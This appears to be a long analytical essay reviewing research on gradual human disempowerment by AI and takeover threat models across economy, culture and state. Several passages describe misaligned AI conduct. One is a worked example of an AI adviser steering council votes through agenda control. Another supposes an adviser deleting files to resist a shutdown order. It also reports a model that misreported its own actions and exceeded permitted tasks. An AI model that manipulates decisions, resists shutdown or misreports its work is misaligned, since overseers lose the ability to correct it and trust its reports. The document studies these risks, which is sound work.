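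However, the bureau's measure covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60%. FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* is a closer match because it covers the whole economy, but it stops in 2023. The US Commerce Department's more recent measure for the whole economy, reported in Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, counts workers' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, gives the high point of the bureau's series.

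| Measure of labour's share in the United States | High point | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP (FRED) | 64.9% (1970) | 56.8% (2023) |
| Share of nonfarm business output (Phillips; The Tribune) | 66.2% (late 1960) | 53.0% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Share of gross domestic income (Hindustan Times) | about 58% (1970) | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |

All three have fallen a long way, but AI can't explain most of the fall, which began in the 1970s. Economists blame cheaper computing, globalisation, weaker unions and the rise of very large, productive companies. So far, even the recent surprising productivity gains predate AI, according to Gregory Daco, the chief economist of EY-Parthenon, cited in Roytburg (2026), *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. The figures therefore show that workers' share of income can fall for half a century while their pay still rises,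 but not that the process described in the paper has begun. Since the end of 2000, output per hour in the United States has grown by 66% and hourly compensation by 25%, both after inflation, although part of the gap comes from using different inflation measures.

Earlier machines replaced people at some tasks and left them others. When tractors took over farm work, people moved to factories, and later to offices. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it may eventually do almost any mental work, including whatever new work it creates. They give four reasons why companies would use it in place of people:

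- A firm that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to rivals whose AI systems choose investments and suppliers faster and better.
- A person needs years to learn a profession. A company can copy a trained AI system as often as its computers allow, and the copies work day and night.
- Employers of people have to pay payroll taxes and follow rules on minimum wages and safety. Few such costs apply to AI, and lawmakers may be slow to add them.
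- Once people expect machines to overtake them, they invest less in human skills. Companies cut their training programmes and students avoid the field, which makes human workers less competitive than they would otherwise have been.

For these reasons to hold, AI systems only need to be cheap and good at the work. The last reason also means that disempowerment could start before the systems are ready, because expecting capable AI is enough to make firms stop training people.

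A stylised graph in the paper shows one possible path for wages, in which they rise for some time and then collapse. A translator's pay could follow the same path. Suppose a translator finishes one contract a day, and AI drafts raise this to five. Even if the price per contract halves, the translator earns two and a half times as much. Then the AI system learns to check its own drafts as well as the translator could. Clients now have no reason to pay a person more than the AI system costs to run, which is unrelated to what a person needs to live on. In the past, the translator could have moved to another occupation, but if AI does the other occupations equally well, wages fall everywhere.

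Wages would rise early on this path too, so rising wages are weak evidence that people aren't being disempowered. But the path depends on AI being able to replace people almost completely. If even a few important tasks still required a person, those tasks could become very well paid.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but have less and less influence. Suppose people receive 60% of all income, and then the economy grows tenfold while their total income doubles. They can buy twice as much, but their share of income has fallen to 12%. A company choosing between building a hospital and a chip factory will now more often choose the chip factory, because most of the money comes from other automated companies.

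In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs. The same growth could bring this about if the AI economy competes with people for scarce resources such as land, water and energy. If this competition raises their price fourfold while people's income doubles, people can afford only half as much of them as before. Christiano had calculated that people could live very well on a small share of a vastly larger economy's income. This is plausible for goods that machines make cheaper, such as clothes and medicines, but less certain for farmland, whose supply is nearly fixed.

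Christiano's calculation also assumes that people keep their share of the income. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter asked how shareholders would lose theirs. Part of the answer has to involve the state, because property has value only as long as courts and police protect it.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean roughly the beliefs, values, customs and art that people pass on to one another. People control it explicitly when they decide what to read, praise, ban or teach their children. They also control it less obviously, because until now every idea has needed living people to adopt and spread it.

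No culture has been able to do without human beings. A belief that quickly kills everyone who holds it disappears with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, have almost died out because they could gain members only through conversion and adoption. This dependence on people limits how much a culture can harm them, but only loosely, because an ideology can spread faster than it kills. Some ideologies have driven people to mass murder or suicide.

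AI systems can write stories, compose music, recommend what to watch and keep people company. Printing and television also changed which ideas spread, but people still had to come up with the ideas and believe them. If AI systems also summarise, discuss and pass on what other AI systems have written, an idea could spread without anyone believing it, even if it harmed everyone it reached.

People would let this happen for ordinary reasons. An AI companion is always available and never gets bored. A film made for one viewer may please that viewer more than one made for millions. People have also had little time to develop defences against AI persuasion. Most adults have learned to distrust advertisements, but they have no comparable experience with a friendly AI that uses detailed information about them and can keep arguing indefinitely.

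In the relative version of cultural disempowerment, people enjoy better entertainment than ever but have little say in where their culture is heading. In the absolute version, the culture works against them, for example by persuading them that having children is selfish or that people should not govern themselves. Either version could arise without any AI system intending it. A system that recommends whatever holds people's attention would spread these ideas if they held attention well.

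The LessWrong commenter who asked about the shareholders was also sceptical about culture. They expected better AI content and AI friends, but did not see how these would leave everyone completely deceived about the state of the world. But it is enough for the paper's argument that people find it harder to agree on a response. Tailored media could have that effect even on well-informed people, because each of them would follow a different set of events. The cultural argument has less evidence behind it than the economic one, because economists have measured labour's share for decades, while nobody has a comparable measure of how much of a culture people control.

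### The state

States need people for money, for force and for administration. Most governments depend largely on taxes on people's wages and purchases, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and productive. They also need soldiers, police officers, judges and clerks, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet commanders held back from storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed within days. Elections, courts and protests also give citizens explicit control.

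AI could end all three forms of dependence. If AI companies earn most of the income, the state can fund itself by taxing their profits, and Kulveit and colleagues expect such a state to have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. If drones and robots do the work of the police, protesters will no longer face officers who might have relatives among them. And if AI systems draft the laws, apply them and decide appeals, the law may become too complicated for people to follow without an AI system to explain it. Christiano's 2021 story also included treaties that nobody fully understood.

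Governments have strong reasons to replace people with AI. AI administrators could process an application in seconds, and voters like good services. States also compete with one another, so a government that keeps people in its army's chain of command may fear losing to one that doesn't.

The closest precedent is the rentier state, which gets most of its money from selling a natural resource, usually oil, and little from taxing its citizens. Several Persian Gulf monarchies, for example, levy no income tax on wages and give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government. This is close to relative disempowerment. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to bargain with them, and citizens have less leverage if it refuses.

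Norway is an exception. It grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, but its democratic institutions were well established before it found the oil. This suggests that explicit control can survive without much economic dependence on citizens if it starts out strong. Norway also still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them as soldiers, officials and workers, so it has lost only a small part of its dependence on them. We therefore can't tell from Norway or the Gulf monarchies what would happen in a state that didn't need its citizens at all.

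The precedent is also limited because every rentier state still has people in charge, and they are often very rich. So the oil states are good evidence of power concentration, where rulers who don't need their people's labour or taxes may stop listening to them, but not of the rulers themselves losing control. That would happen only if the rulers became as dispensable as everyone else, for example by relying on AI advice they can't judge and falling behind rival states whenever they overrule it.

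### How the three make one another worse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one of these systems fails, it can also put pressure on the others that people might use to repair it. A parliament could protect jobs that the market would eliminate, or a popular movement could boycott the companies involved. But companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to spend part of that profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and success makes them richer still.

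The lorry drivers show how this could work. Suppose a few haulage firms in a country buy self-driving lorries and charge less, so the other firms either do the same or close. Some drivers become dispatchers until AI agents take over that job too, after which a strike could no longer empty the supermarkets.

The drivers then ask parliament to require a person in every cab. By now the treasury has lost the income tax that the drivers used to pay and relies more on tax from the few remaining haulage firms. The firms warn, correctly, that the rule would make food more expensive and that they might move their headquarters abroad. The drivers respond by blocking a motorway, and automated tow trucks clear it overnight. In earlier years, the government would have had to send police officers to drag the drivers away in front of the cameras, and might have preferred to negotiate.

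Public opinion changes as well. The firms publish accurate accident statistics showing that their lorries are safer than human drivers, and AI systems turn the statistics into videos tailored to different audiences. Many former drivers spend their evenings with AI companions instead of at the union hall. They are less lonely, but the union has trouble finding members. After some years, most people think it is reckless for a human to drive a lorry, and parliament drops the proposal. The firms use the savings to automate their warehouses.

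No AI system in the example has to lie or disobey, and each step has some merit. Goods are cheaper and fewer people die on the roads. But the drivers have lost the leverage they had from striking, their importance to the treasury as taxpayers, and much of the public's sympathy, and each loss made the others harder to prevent.

Parliament might then tax the haulage firms and pay the drivers a generous allowance, which could leave them better off than when they were driving. But their income would depend on a law that parliament can change, rather than on wages that employers had to pay. Redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. It works only as long as the state remains aligned with its citizens, and the state would have to support people whom the labour market used to support, just as it is becoming less dependent on them. A cultural remedy, such as a custom of buying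 only from firms that employ people, would likewise last only if people kept control of their culture and had money to spend.

Pensioners are a good argument against this worry. Most of them no longer work, yet democracies pay them large sums every year, mainly because they vote and younger people think they deserve it. Votes might likewise be enough to secure support for everyone. But pensioners live in societies that still depend on their children and grandchildren, who pay the taxes, serve in the police and expect to grow old themselves. A population in which almost nobody works would not have such allies.

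Jason Draho of UBS Global Wealth Management told a reporter in late 2026 that if workers' share of income continues to fall sharply, political pushback will begin, which limits how low the share can go (Hindustan Times). Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that this limit weakens as the share falls, because companies gain money and the government comes to depend on them. People would be best able to act early, when most were still doing well and had the least reason to act.

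### How the paper ends

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish their account from the two dangers most work on AI risk covers, which are deliberate misuse by people (such as an attack with a new biological weapon) and the standard takeover story. Among earlier writers, they are closest to Christiano and Critch. But Christiano expected robots to take over by force about a year after the gradual phase, whereas in the 2025 paper the gradual phase continues to the end.

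At first, people lose influence while their lives improve. Later, the AI economy needs more land and energy, human welfare no longer carries much weight in the culture, and the state no longer needs its citizens. People might then try to take power back by force. Rebels have often won because soldiers changed sides or refused to shoot. Automated security forces would do neither unless somebody had built them to, so a revolt would be hopeless. With no way to correct the course through markets, political movements or revolt, people might lose the resources they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues regard the loss of influence as effectively irreversible and think it could plausibly lead to human extinction.

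"Gradual Disempowerment" says that all this could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking". The word "coordinated" excludes a joint revolt by AI systems, but it would still allow a company's trading system to hoard money, or a ministry's AI system to resist cuts to its budget, as long as they weren't working together.

"Gradual Disempowerment" describes in detail why governments would automate their police and armies. It covers in much less detail what the AI systems in charge of them would want, although how the scenario ends depends on this. Suppose the drivers in the motorway example return years later, hungry this time, and block the power line to a data centre, which the government's drones have orders to clear.

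If the drones obey a president or a few owners who could call them off, the result is power concentration. If they defy their orders to pursue their own aims, the result is an AI takeover. For everyone to lose control without any AI system defecting, the orders have to come from a process that nobody controls. For instance, one AI system at the ministry might set a target for public order, another might draft orders to meet it, and the minister might sign whatever arrives because the last minister who refused lost the job. This version, in which the drones and every other machine in the ministry obey, fits the paper best.

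It is harder to see how this version ends in extinction. Shulman's objection to Critch applies here too, since honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the main states in time to strike a bargain. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that leaders may be unable to act on the warning, because any state that feeds its people at the expense of its machines falls behind. Extinction is still easier to imagine if the AI systems don't give the warning, or if they understate it because earlier systems were replaced after making alarming reports. In either case the systems are misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the outcome no longer follows from competition alone.

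"Gradual Disempowerment" says that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient", but they could still make a great difference. Mowshowitz goes further. He thinks gradual disempowerment happens by default even if developers succeed in aligning each AI system with its user, and that people probably wouldn't survive it for long.

Claim (a), that no AI system chooses to resist, holds throughout the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe. Claim (b), that no single event settles the outcome, also holds, although a law that handed the police over to machines would come close to being such an event. They do not argue for claim (c), that there is no stage at which defection first becomes able to succeed, and their own account of the security forces makes it hard to believe. A robot police force that can defeat any uprising for the government could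 also defeat one if it had stopped obeying the government. The only protection left would be an off switch that did not depend on the machines, and whoever held it would have a great deal of power. So unless somebody keeps such a switch, the decisive defection moment comes by the time revolt becomes hopeless.

From then on, people's survival depends on the machines' goals as well as the incentives the machines face. If those goals include human welfare, the machines might refuse to let people starve, a defection that most people would welcome. If the machines have other goals, humans could not stop them by force.

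### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues state that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Their own proposals are of four kinds:

- Researchers could measure how much influence people still have, for instance by tracking labour's share of income or the share of important decisions that AI systems make.
- Governments could limit the influence of AI by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own or taxing the income they generate.
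- People could strengthen their own influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, and through AI delegates that argue for their interests and keep pace with other AI systems.
- Researchers could study how to keep a whole society aligned with people when it contains many AI systems and institutions that affect one another.

The limits on AI would probably need an international agreement, because a country that adopted them alone would be at a disadvantage to its rivals, a problem that recurs throughout the paper. Measurement is easier and would help people see the change while they could still respond, but falling figures don't by themselves make anyone act. Labour's share of income, for example, has been visibly falling for half a century.

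The proposals would also affect the decisive defection moment in different ways. Keeping people in the police and army would delay the time when revolt becomes hopeless, and with it the time when a refusal by the machines would succeed. AI delegates could have the opposite effect. A delegate may help a citizen who can't follow a negotiation between AI systems, but it is another AI system that the citizen has to trust without being able to check the negotiation.

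## Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk and RAND's model: a threshold instead of an event

Kulveit and colleagues describe a long decline but do not identify the stage at which people can no longer reverse it. Two other accounts focus on that stage, and in both, people cross a threshold without noticing. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh places the threshold where society has become so fragile that a single shock can bring it down. Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, place it where people have lost so much power that decisions no longer depend on them.

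### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers.

Under the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe would be an abrupt event on a huge scale, as in Bostrom's takeover story. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, holds that an existential catastrophe is by its nature a single decisive event. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event caused a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

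The argument draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A failing power station can overload its neighbours, which then fail and overload theirs. The failures soon stop if the grid has plenty of spare capacity, but the same fault can black out a country if it has very little. Kasirzadeh thinks societies have thresholds of this kind, and that many separate AI systems could use up their spare capacity even if none of the systems is dangerous by itself.

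Kasirzadeh also hopes to reconcile researchers who study present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and misinformation, with those who study extinction. The two groups mostly work apart. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told CNN in 2023 that his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a critic of AI's present harms, and that hers were not "existentially serious". If harms accumulate as Kasirzadeh describes, the two groups are studying different stages of one process.

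### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario called "Perfect Storm MISTER". It is set in 2040, when AI assistants, AI agents and internet-connected appliances run much of daily life. The letters stand for these developments:

- **Manipulation:** AI systems produce propaganda for each individual and adjust it to how that person responds. So many forgeries circulate that rational public debate becomes nearly impossible.
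- **Insecurity:** Criminals break into household devices such as fridges, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can't tell whether a message really comes from a friend.
- **Surveillance and the erosion of Trust:** Democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do. People change their behaviour because somebody might be watching.
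- **Economic destabilisation:** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Corporate resistance to taxes has kept a universal basic income from working. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
- **Rights infringement:** AI systems routinely breach people's privacy and single some of them out unfairly.

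These problems make one another worse. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Someone who has lost a job to a machine may be more willing to believe a forged video about a minister, and a government that faces angry crowds has more reason to watch them.

The collapse begins with an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to restore order together. AI systems that made small errors in calm conditions make large ones in the turmoil, which disrupts hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

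### How well the scenario supports the hypothesis

Kasirzadeh does not say who launches the attack. If criminals order it and their software obeys, claim (a), that no AI system chooses to resist, holds throughout. If the networks of hijacked devices attack on their own initiative, the scenario looks more like an AI rebellion, though a very destructive one that leaves nobody in control.

Claim (b), that no single event settles the outcome, is harder to judge because the scenario has an obvious turning point. Kasirzadeh would answer that the attack matters only because society was already weak, and that another shock would have come if this one had not. But an attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster in any year. A small trigger, such as a bank failure of the kind governments now deal with in a weekend, would illustrate the hypothesis better.

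Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years. Kasirzadeh also addresses the objection that the model is too complex to be useful, replying that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should monitor how harms add up. But nobody yet knows where the thresholds are.

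Claim (c), that defection never becomes newly able to succeed, is more plausible in Kasirzadeh's scenario than in accounts such as Kulveit and colleagues', where machines run institutions smoothly without people, at least if success means gaining control. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, institutions break down, and the AI systems depend on the same power grid as everyone else. A system that defected in 2040 might well be able to wreck civilisation, but it would have trouble taking it over unless robots could repair the power stations.

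### RAND's model of group decisions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. In this theory, a decisive coalition is a set of members who get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. The coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end this power. A council of nine that decides by majority vote has 126 minimal decisive coalitions, one for each way of choosing five of its members.

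Moon and Boudreaux propose to measure how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. AI can reduce people's power over decisions in three ways:

- **Human disenfranchisement** means that fewer people take part in decisions. If software takes over the work of six councillors and the council abolishes their seats, any two of the remaining three can decide everything.
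- **AI enfranchisement** means that AI systems become members of the deciding group. If they hold four of the nine seats, the five human members can still get their way by staying united. If they gain one more seat, the AI systems can outvote all the humans, who now need at least one AI vote to pass anything. That fifth appointment looks no different from the four before it.
- **Agenda control** means that AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

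In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three. The AI system has no vote, but people never learn about the options it leaves out.

The model has a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The simplest case is a dictator. But a jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal decisive coalition, all of its members, so the number of coalitions doesn't by itself show that anyone has lost power. The coalition's size and members also matter. A coalition of three generals is a concentration of power, while a coalition of AI systems means that people in general have lost control.

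### An example of agenda control

Suppose a town has three districts, each with three of the nine council seats, and councillors vote for whichever option gives their own district more money. An AI adviser drafts the budgets and decides the order of the votes. The table shows what each district would receive, in millions of pounds.

| District | Current budget | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
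| North | 40 | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| South | 20 | 40 | 50 | 15 |
| East | 30 | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| Total for the districts | 90 | 90 | 90 | 75 |

The adviser first puts Plan A against the current budget. South and East gain from Plan A, so it passes by six votes to three. The adviser then puts Plan B against Plan A, and North and South vote for Plan B. Finally, the adviser puts Plan C against Plan B. North and East prefer Plan C, which also wins by six to three, and the adviser closes the meeting.

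Every district now receives £5 million less than under the current budget. The remaining £15 million goes to new computing equipment. The councillors held all nine seats, each plan won a clear majority, and all 126 minimal coalitions still consist entirely of people. Someone who monitored only the votes would see no loss of human power.

The adviser could do this without wanting power. If its developers trained it to write budgets that score well for modernisation, it might find this order of votes by trial and error, much as the systems in Christiano's first story learn to manipulate people because doing so improves their results.

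The trick would fail if the councillors knew the whole order of votes in advance, because South and East would see that Plan B leads to Plan C and refuse to move from Plan A to Plan B. The adviser also has to keep any motion to restore the old budget off the agenda, since it would win by nine votes to none. Human committee chairs can use the same methods, but councillors can usually follow what a chair is doing, while an AI adviser might draft thousands of motions that nobody has time to compare.

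Moon and Boudreaux recommend a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for matters such as military operations and critical infrastructure. That would prevent the AI systems in the earlier example from gaining their fifth seat, but it would not help with the budget. Boudreaux's other warning signs are more useful there. He suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. These signs can mislead, since people may stop overriding a system because its advice has improved.

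### When the loss is permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a stricter test. Their definition of permanent human disempowerment requires that humanity lose meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Delegation alone doesn't meet this test. For example, a city that lets software run its water supply can still reverse that decision if it has engineers who could replace the software.

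The definition separates how much influence people have now from how likely they are to keep or regain it. A country with little control during a crisis might have a good chance of regaining it, while one that seems fully in control might be closing the last college that trains the engineers it would need to stay that way.

Sienicki and Sienicki also divide the total risk into two parts. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let Q be the chance that people would come through such a catastrophe without extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Then:

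Total existential risk = P(C) × (1 − Q) + the risk of a permanent loss without any such catastrophe

They give no estimates. As an illustration, if the probability of C were 10% and Q were 80%, the first term would be 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. Kasirzadeh's perfect storm belongs to the first term. The slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe can belong to the second, and it could happen even in a society that avoids every catastrophe.

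Moon and Boudreaux's account has more trouble with the requirement of permanence. Boudreaux told RAND that people might be unable to regain control for three reasons:

- The AI systems would be in charge and would have to decide to give power back, which they might not do.
- People might no longer have the skills to take over.
- Removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

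The sacrifices a recovery requires can delay it for a long time, but people have made enormous sacrifices to regain their independence before. Lost skills are a more serious obstacle, though people could relearn them if they had enough food and time and AI systems would teach them. One reason for pessimism is a model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), in which human ability drops suddenly once AI passes a certain level of capability and barely recovers when people lose access to the AI. Three simpler models predict a gradual decline and a much better recovery. The comparison uses only seven average scores from international school tests between 2003 and 2022, too few to establish that such a threshold exists.

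That leaves the possibility that AI systems decide not to give power back. If people asked for it and the systems refused, this would be defection, and Boudreaux expects that it might succeed. So his end state comes after a decisive moment of defection, even if the systems obeyed every order until then. Claim (c) is false in this account, and claim (a) can hold only until that refusal. If the systems never refused, the loss of power could be permanent only for some other reason, such as competition between states that disadvantages any country that puts people back in charge.

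### Jedlička's criticism

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out people who fight back. In his view, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. use only positive feedback, which reinforces a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the noise grows into a howl. They omit negative feedback, which counteracts a change, as a thermostat does. Jedlička says their scenarios therefore show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, as if technology developed by itself and people merely put up with the results.

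Jedlička points out that people act on what they believe is happening. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over could instead prevent the takeover. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which responses to an expected breakthrough in AI become powerful enough to redirect the technology. This could happen before the breakthrough, through strict laws, mass protest or revolution.

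This has some historical support. The Luddites, English textile workers who feared for their livelihoods, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI, some activists have gone on hunger strike, and others have tried to spoil the data that companies use for training. Jedlička adds that the workers who now face replacement are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He expects people whose income depends on AI to form one bloc and people who have lost out to form another. He also doubts that the whole world would follow one path, since the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI very differently.

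The criticism is partly unfair. The citizens in Kasirzadeh's scenario do resist surveillance, although this only leads to more of it, and the accompanying graph allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt and explain why automated security forces would defeat it. Both accounts include opposition but assume it loses. Jedlička is right that neither gives much attention to early opposition, which would have the best chance of succeeding.

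The historical examples don't settle whether early opposition would win. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. He concedes that failed unrest can strengthen the existing order for decades, that a gradual slide might continue long before any revolt, and that attempts at an AI takeover remain possible. A sufficiently advanced AI system might foresee unrest or provoke it. His argument therefore gives much more reason to doubt a smooth decline than to expect that people would keep control.

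### Opposition in 2026

Public opinion in the United States fits Jedlička's expectation that people would not simply accept rapid change. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 US adults in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

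Turning this concern into policy is harder. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% of respondents trusted neither, and those who chose a party split almost evenly. Data centres have become an issue in several election campaigns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, which is the same competitive pressure that drives the gradual scenarios.

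Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the reporters that his main worry was losing jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Theusch understands the threat and objects to it, unlike the passive onlooker Jedlička finds in the gradual scenarios. But he doesn't see any way to act on his objection, and a society of people like him could still lose control gradually.

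OpenAI provided a more effective example of negative feedback on 28 September 2026, when it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported its own actions, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Earlier that month, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, had called for slower development.

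OpenAI scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, a rare step for a large developer, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The decision shows that a company can give up a commercial advantage when its own tests go badly. But it came from inside the company, after months of incidents involving its models, not from strikers or voters. It also didn't stop development for long. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

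The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra look for deception and actions beyond a model's authority. A model that told the truth, stayed within its instructions and did an accountant's whole job would pass them, and employers could then use it to replace accountants. The tests therefore slow misbehaving AI systems much more than they slow the handover of work to well-behaved ones. Other institutions, such as unions, professional bodies or parliaments, would have to slow that handover.

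### Whether opposition forces a confrontation

Suppose the townspeople discover what happened to their budget. Campaigners win the next election by promising to remove the AI adviser, and the new council orders it to hand over its files and shut down. Until then, the adviser could both pursue a high modernisation score and obey the council, but now it has to either comply or resist.

If the adviser complies, the town regains control of its budget and the slide reverses. If it deletes the files or locks the council out of the accounts, it defects, and claim (a) fails. The campaigners didn't create the adviser's ability to win such a contest; the order only reveals it. As at Hammer Co., the decisive defection moment may have passed unnoticed years earlier, while officials were forgetting how to draw up a budget.

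This is why the timing of opposition matters. Early opponents can't learn much about the adviser's true intentions from its compliance, but they don't need to. They can insist that the town keep its accountants, so that a refusal by the adviser would still fail in later years.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo is pessimistic about formal ways of objecting, such as procedures for contesting an AI system's decisions. In Sahoo's simulations, human institutions lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years. Such procedures and other standard safeguards only delay this to 25 to 35 years. The simulations can't be used to predict how long a real society has, because the results depend on Sahoo's assumptions about how quickly institutions lose their skills. But they do show a real weakness in relying on procedures alone,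 since people need the knowledge and time to use them.

A confrontation might also be between people, with every machine obeying its owner. The company that owns the adviser could take the council to court and instruct the adviser to carry on in the meantime. The adviser would be obeying its owner but would be of no use to the town. Jedlička's two blocs could even fight a civil war with obedient machines. The war might settle who holds power, in which case claim (b) would fail even though no AI system had defected.

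Agenda control could prevent the confrontation from happening. Suppose the council asks the adviser every year for ways to improve the administration. Removing the adviser is one possibility, but it scores badly on cost and never makes the shortlist. The councillors never see the option, so the adviser never has to refuse an order. Opponents outside the council can break this pattern by proposing the removal to voters, as long as they don't rely on the same adviser for their list of options.

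## The intelligence curse: people lose leverage while AI systems obey

An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants can still be a disaster for everyone else. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money as taxpayers, workers and customers, and because they can threaten those in charge by voting or revolting. If AI earns the money and protects those in charge, both reasons weaken, and the powerful stop investing in people. The name alludes to the "resource curse", the tendency of oil-rich states to neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need.

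Three months earlier, Kulveit and colleagues had made much the same argument about the economy and the state. Drago and Laine focus more on the people who stay in charge and their incentives.

### How a firm empties

Drago and Laine imagine a chief executive in 2030 who can rent an AI system for $10,000 a year that works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee. Few companies would dismiss all their junior staff that day. Instead, AI would work its way up the organisation chart, a process they call "pyramid replacement":

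1. Companies hire fewer people at entry level.
2. They stop hiring at entry level and cut back one level up.
3. A recession or a bad quarter gives them a reason to lay off the most junior staff.
4. AI takes over almost all the remaining roles.
5. Only the top executives are left, directing a large number of AI agents.
6. In some firms, the board replaces the executives too.

They call the last step their most speculative, because good judgement and local knowledge might keep human chief executives ahead for years. Regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow the whole process.

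The first two steps require no dismissals, so they might provoke little protest. The people who lose out are graduates who were never hired, so they have no workplace where they could strike.

### When money can buy talent

Laine's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) describes another loss. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that outperforms people at most paid work. Laine uses "capital" to mean factories, data centres and software, as well as the money to buy them.

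At present, talent is hard to buy, even with a lot of money. Investors often cannot tell who is brilliant, few people are, and some of those care more about their work than about pay. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. But an investor who could run as many copies of the best AI engineer as the available computers allowed would not need to find the next Wright brothers, and could start hundreds of companies without a human founder.

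This would close the main route by which people who start with nothing become powerful enough to change society. Drago and Laine compare the result to feudalism, except that a family might owe its rank to an ancestor who worked at OpenAI rather than one who fought in an important battle.

One reader of the essay objected that Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, even though it had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had more money and data than either company. Laine could accept this example, because it shows talent beating capital while the talent is still human. Another reader pointed out that Roman emperors and medieval lords also thought their power was permanent, until new technology undermined it.

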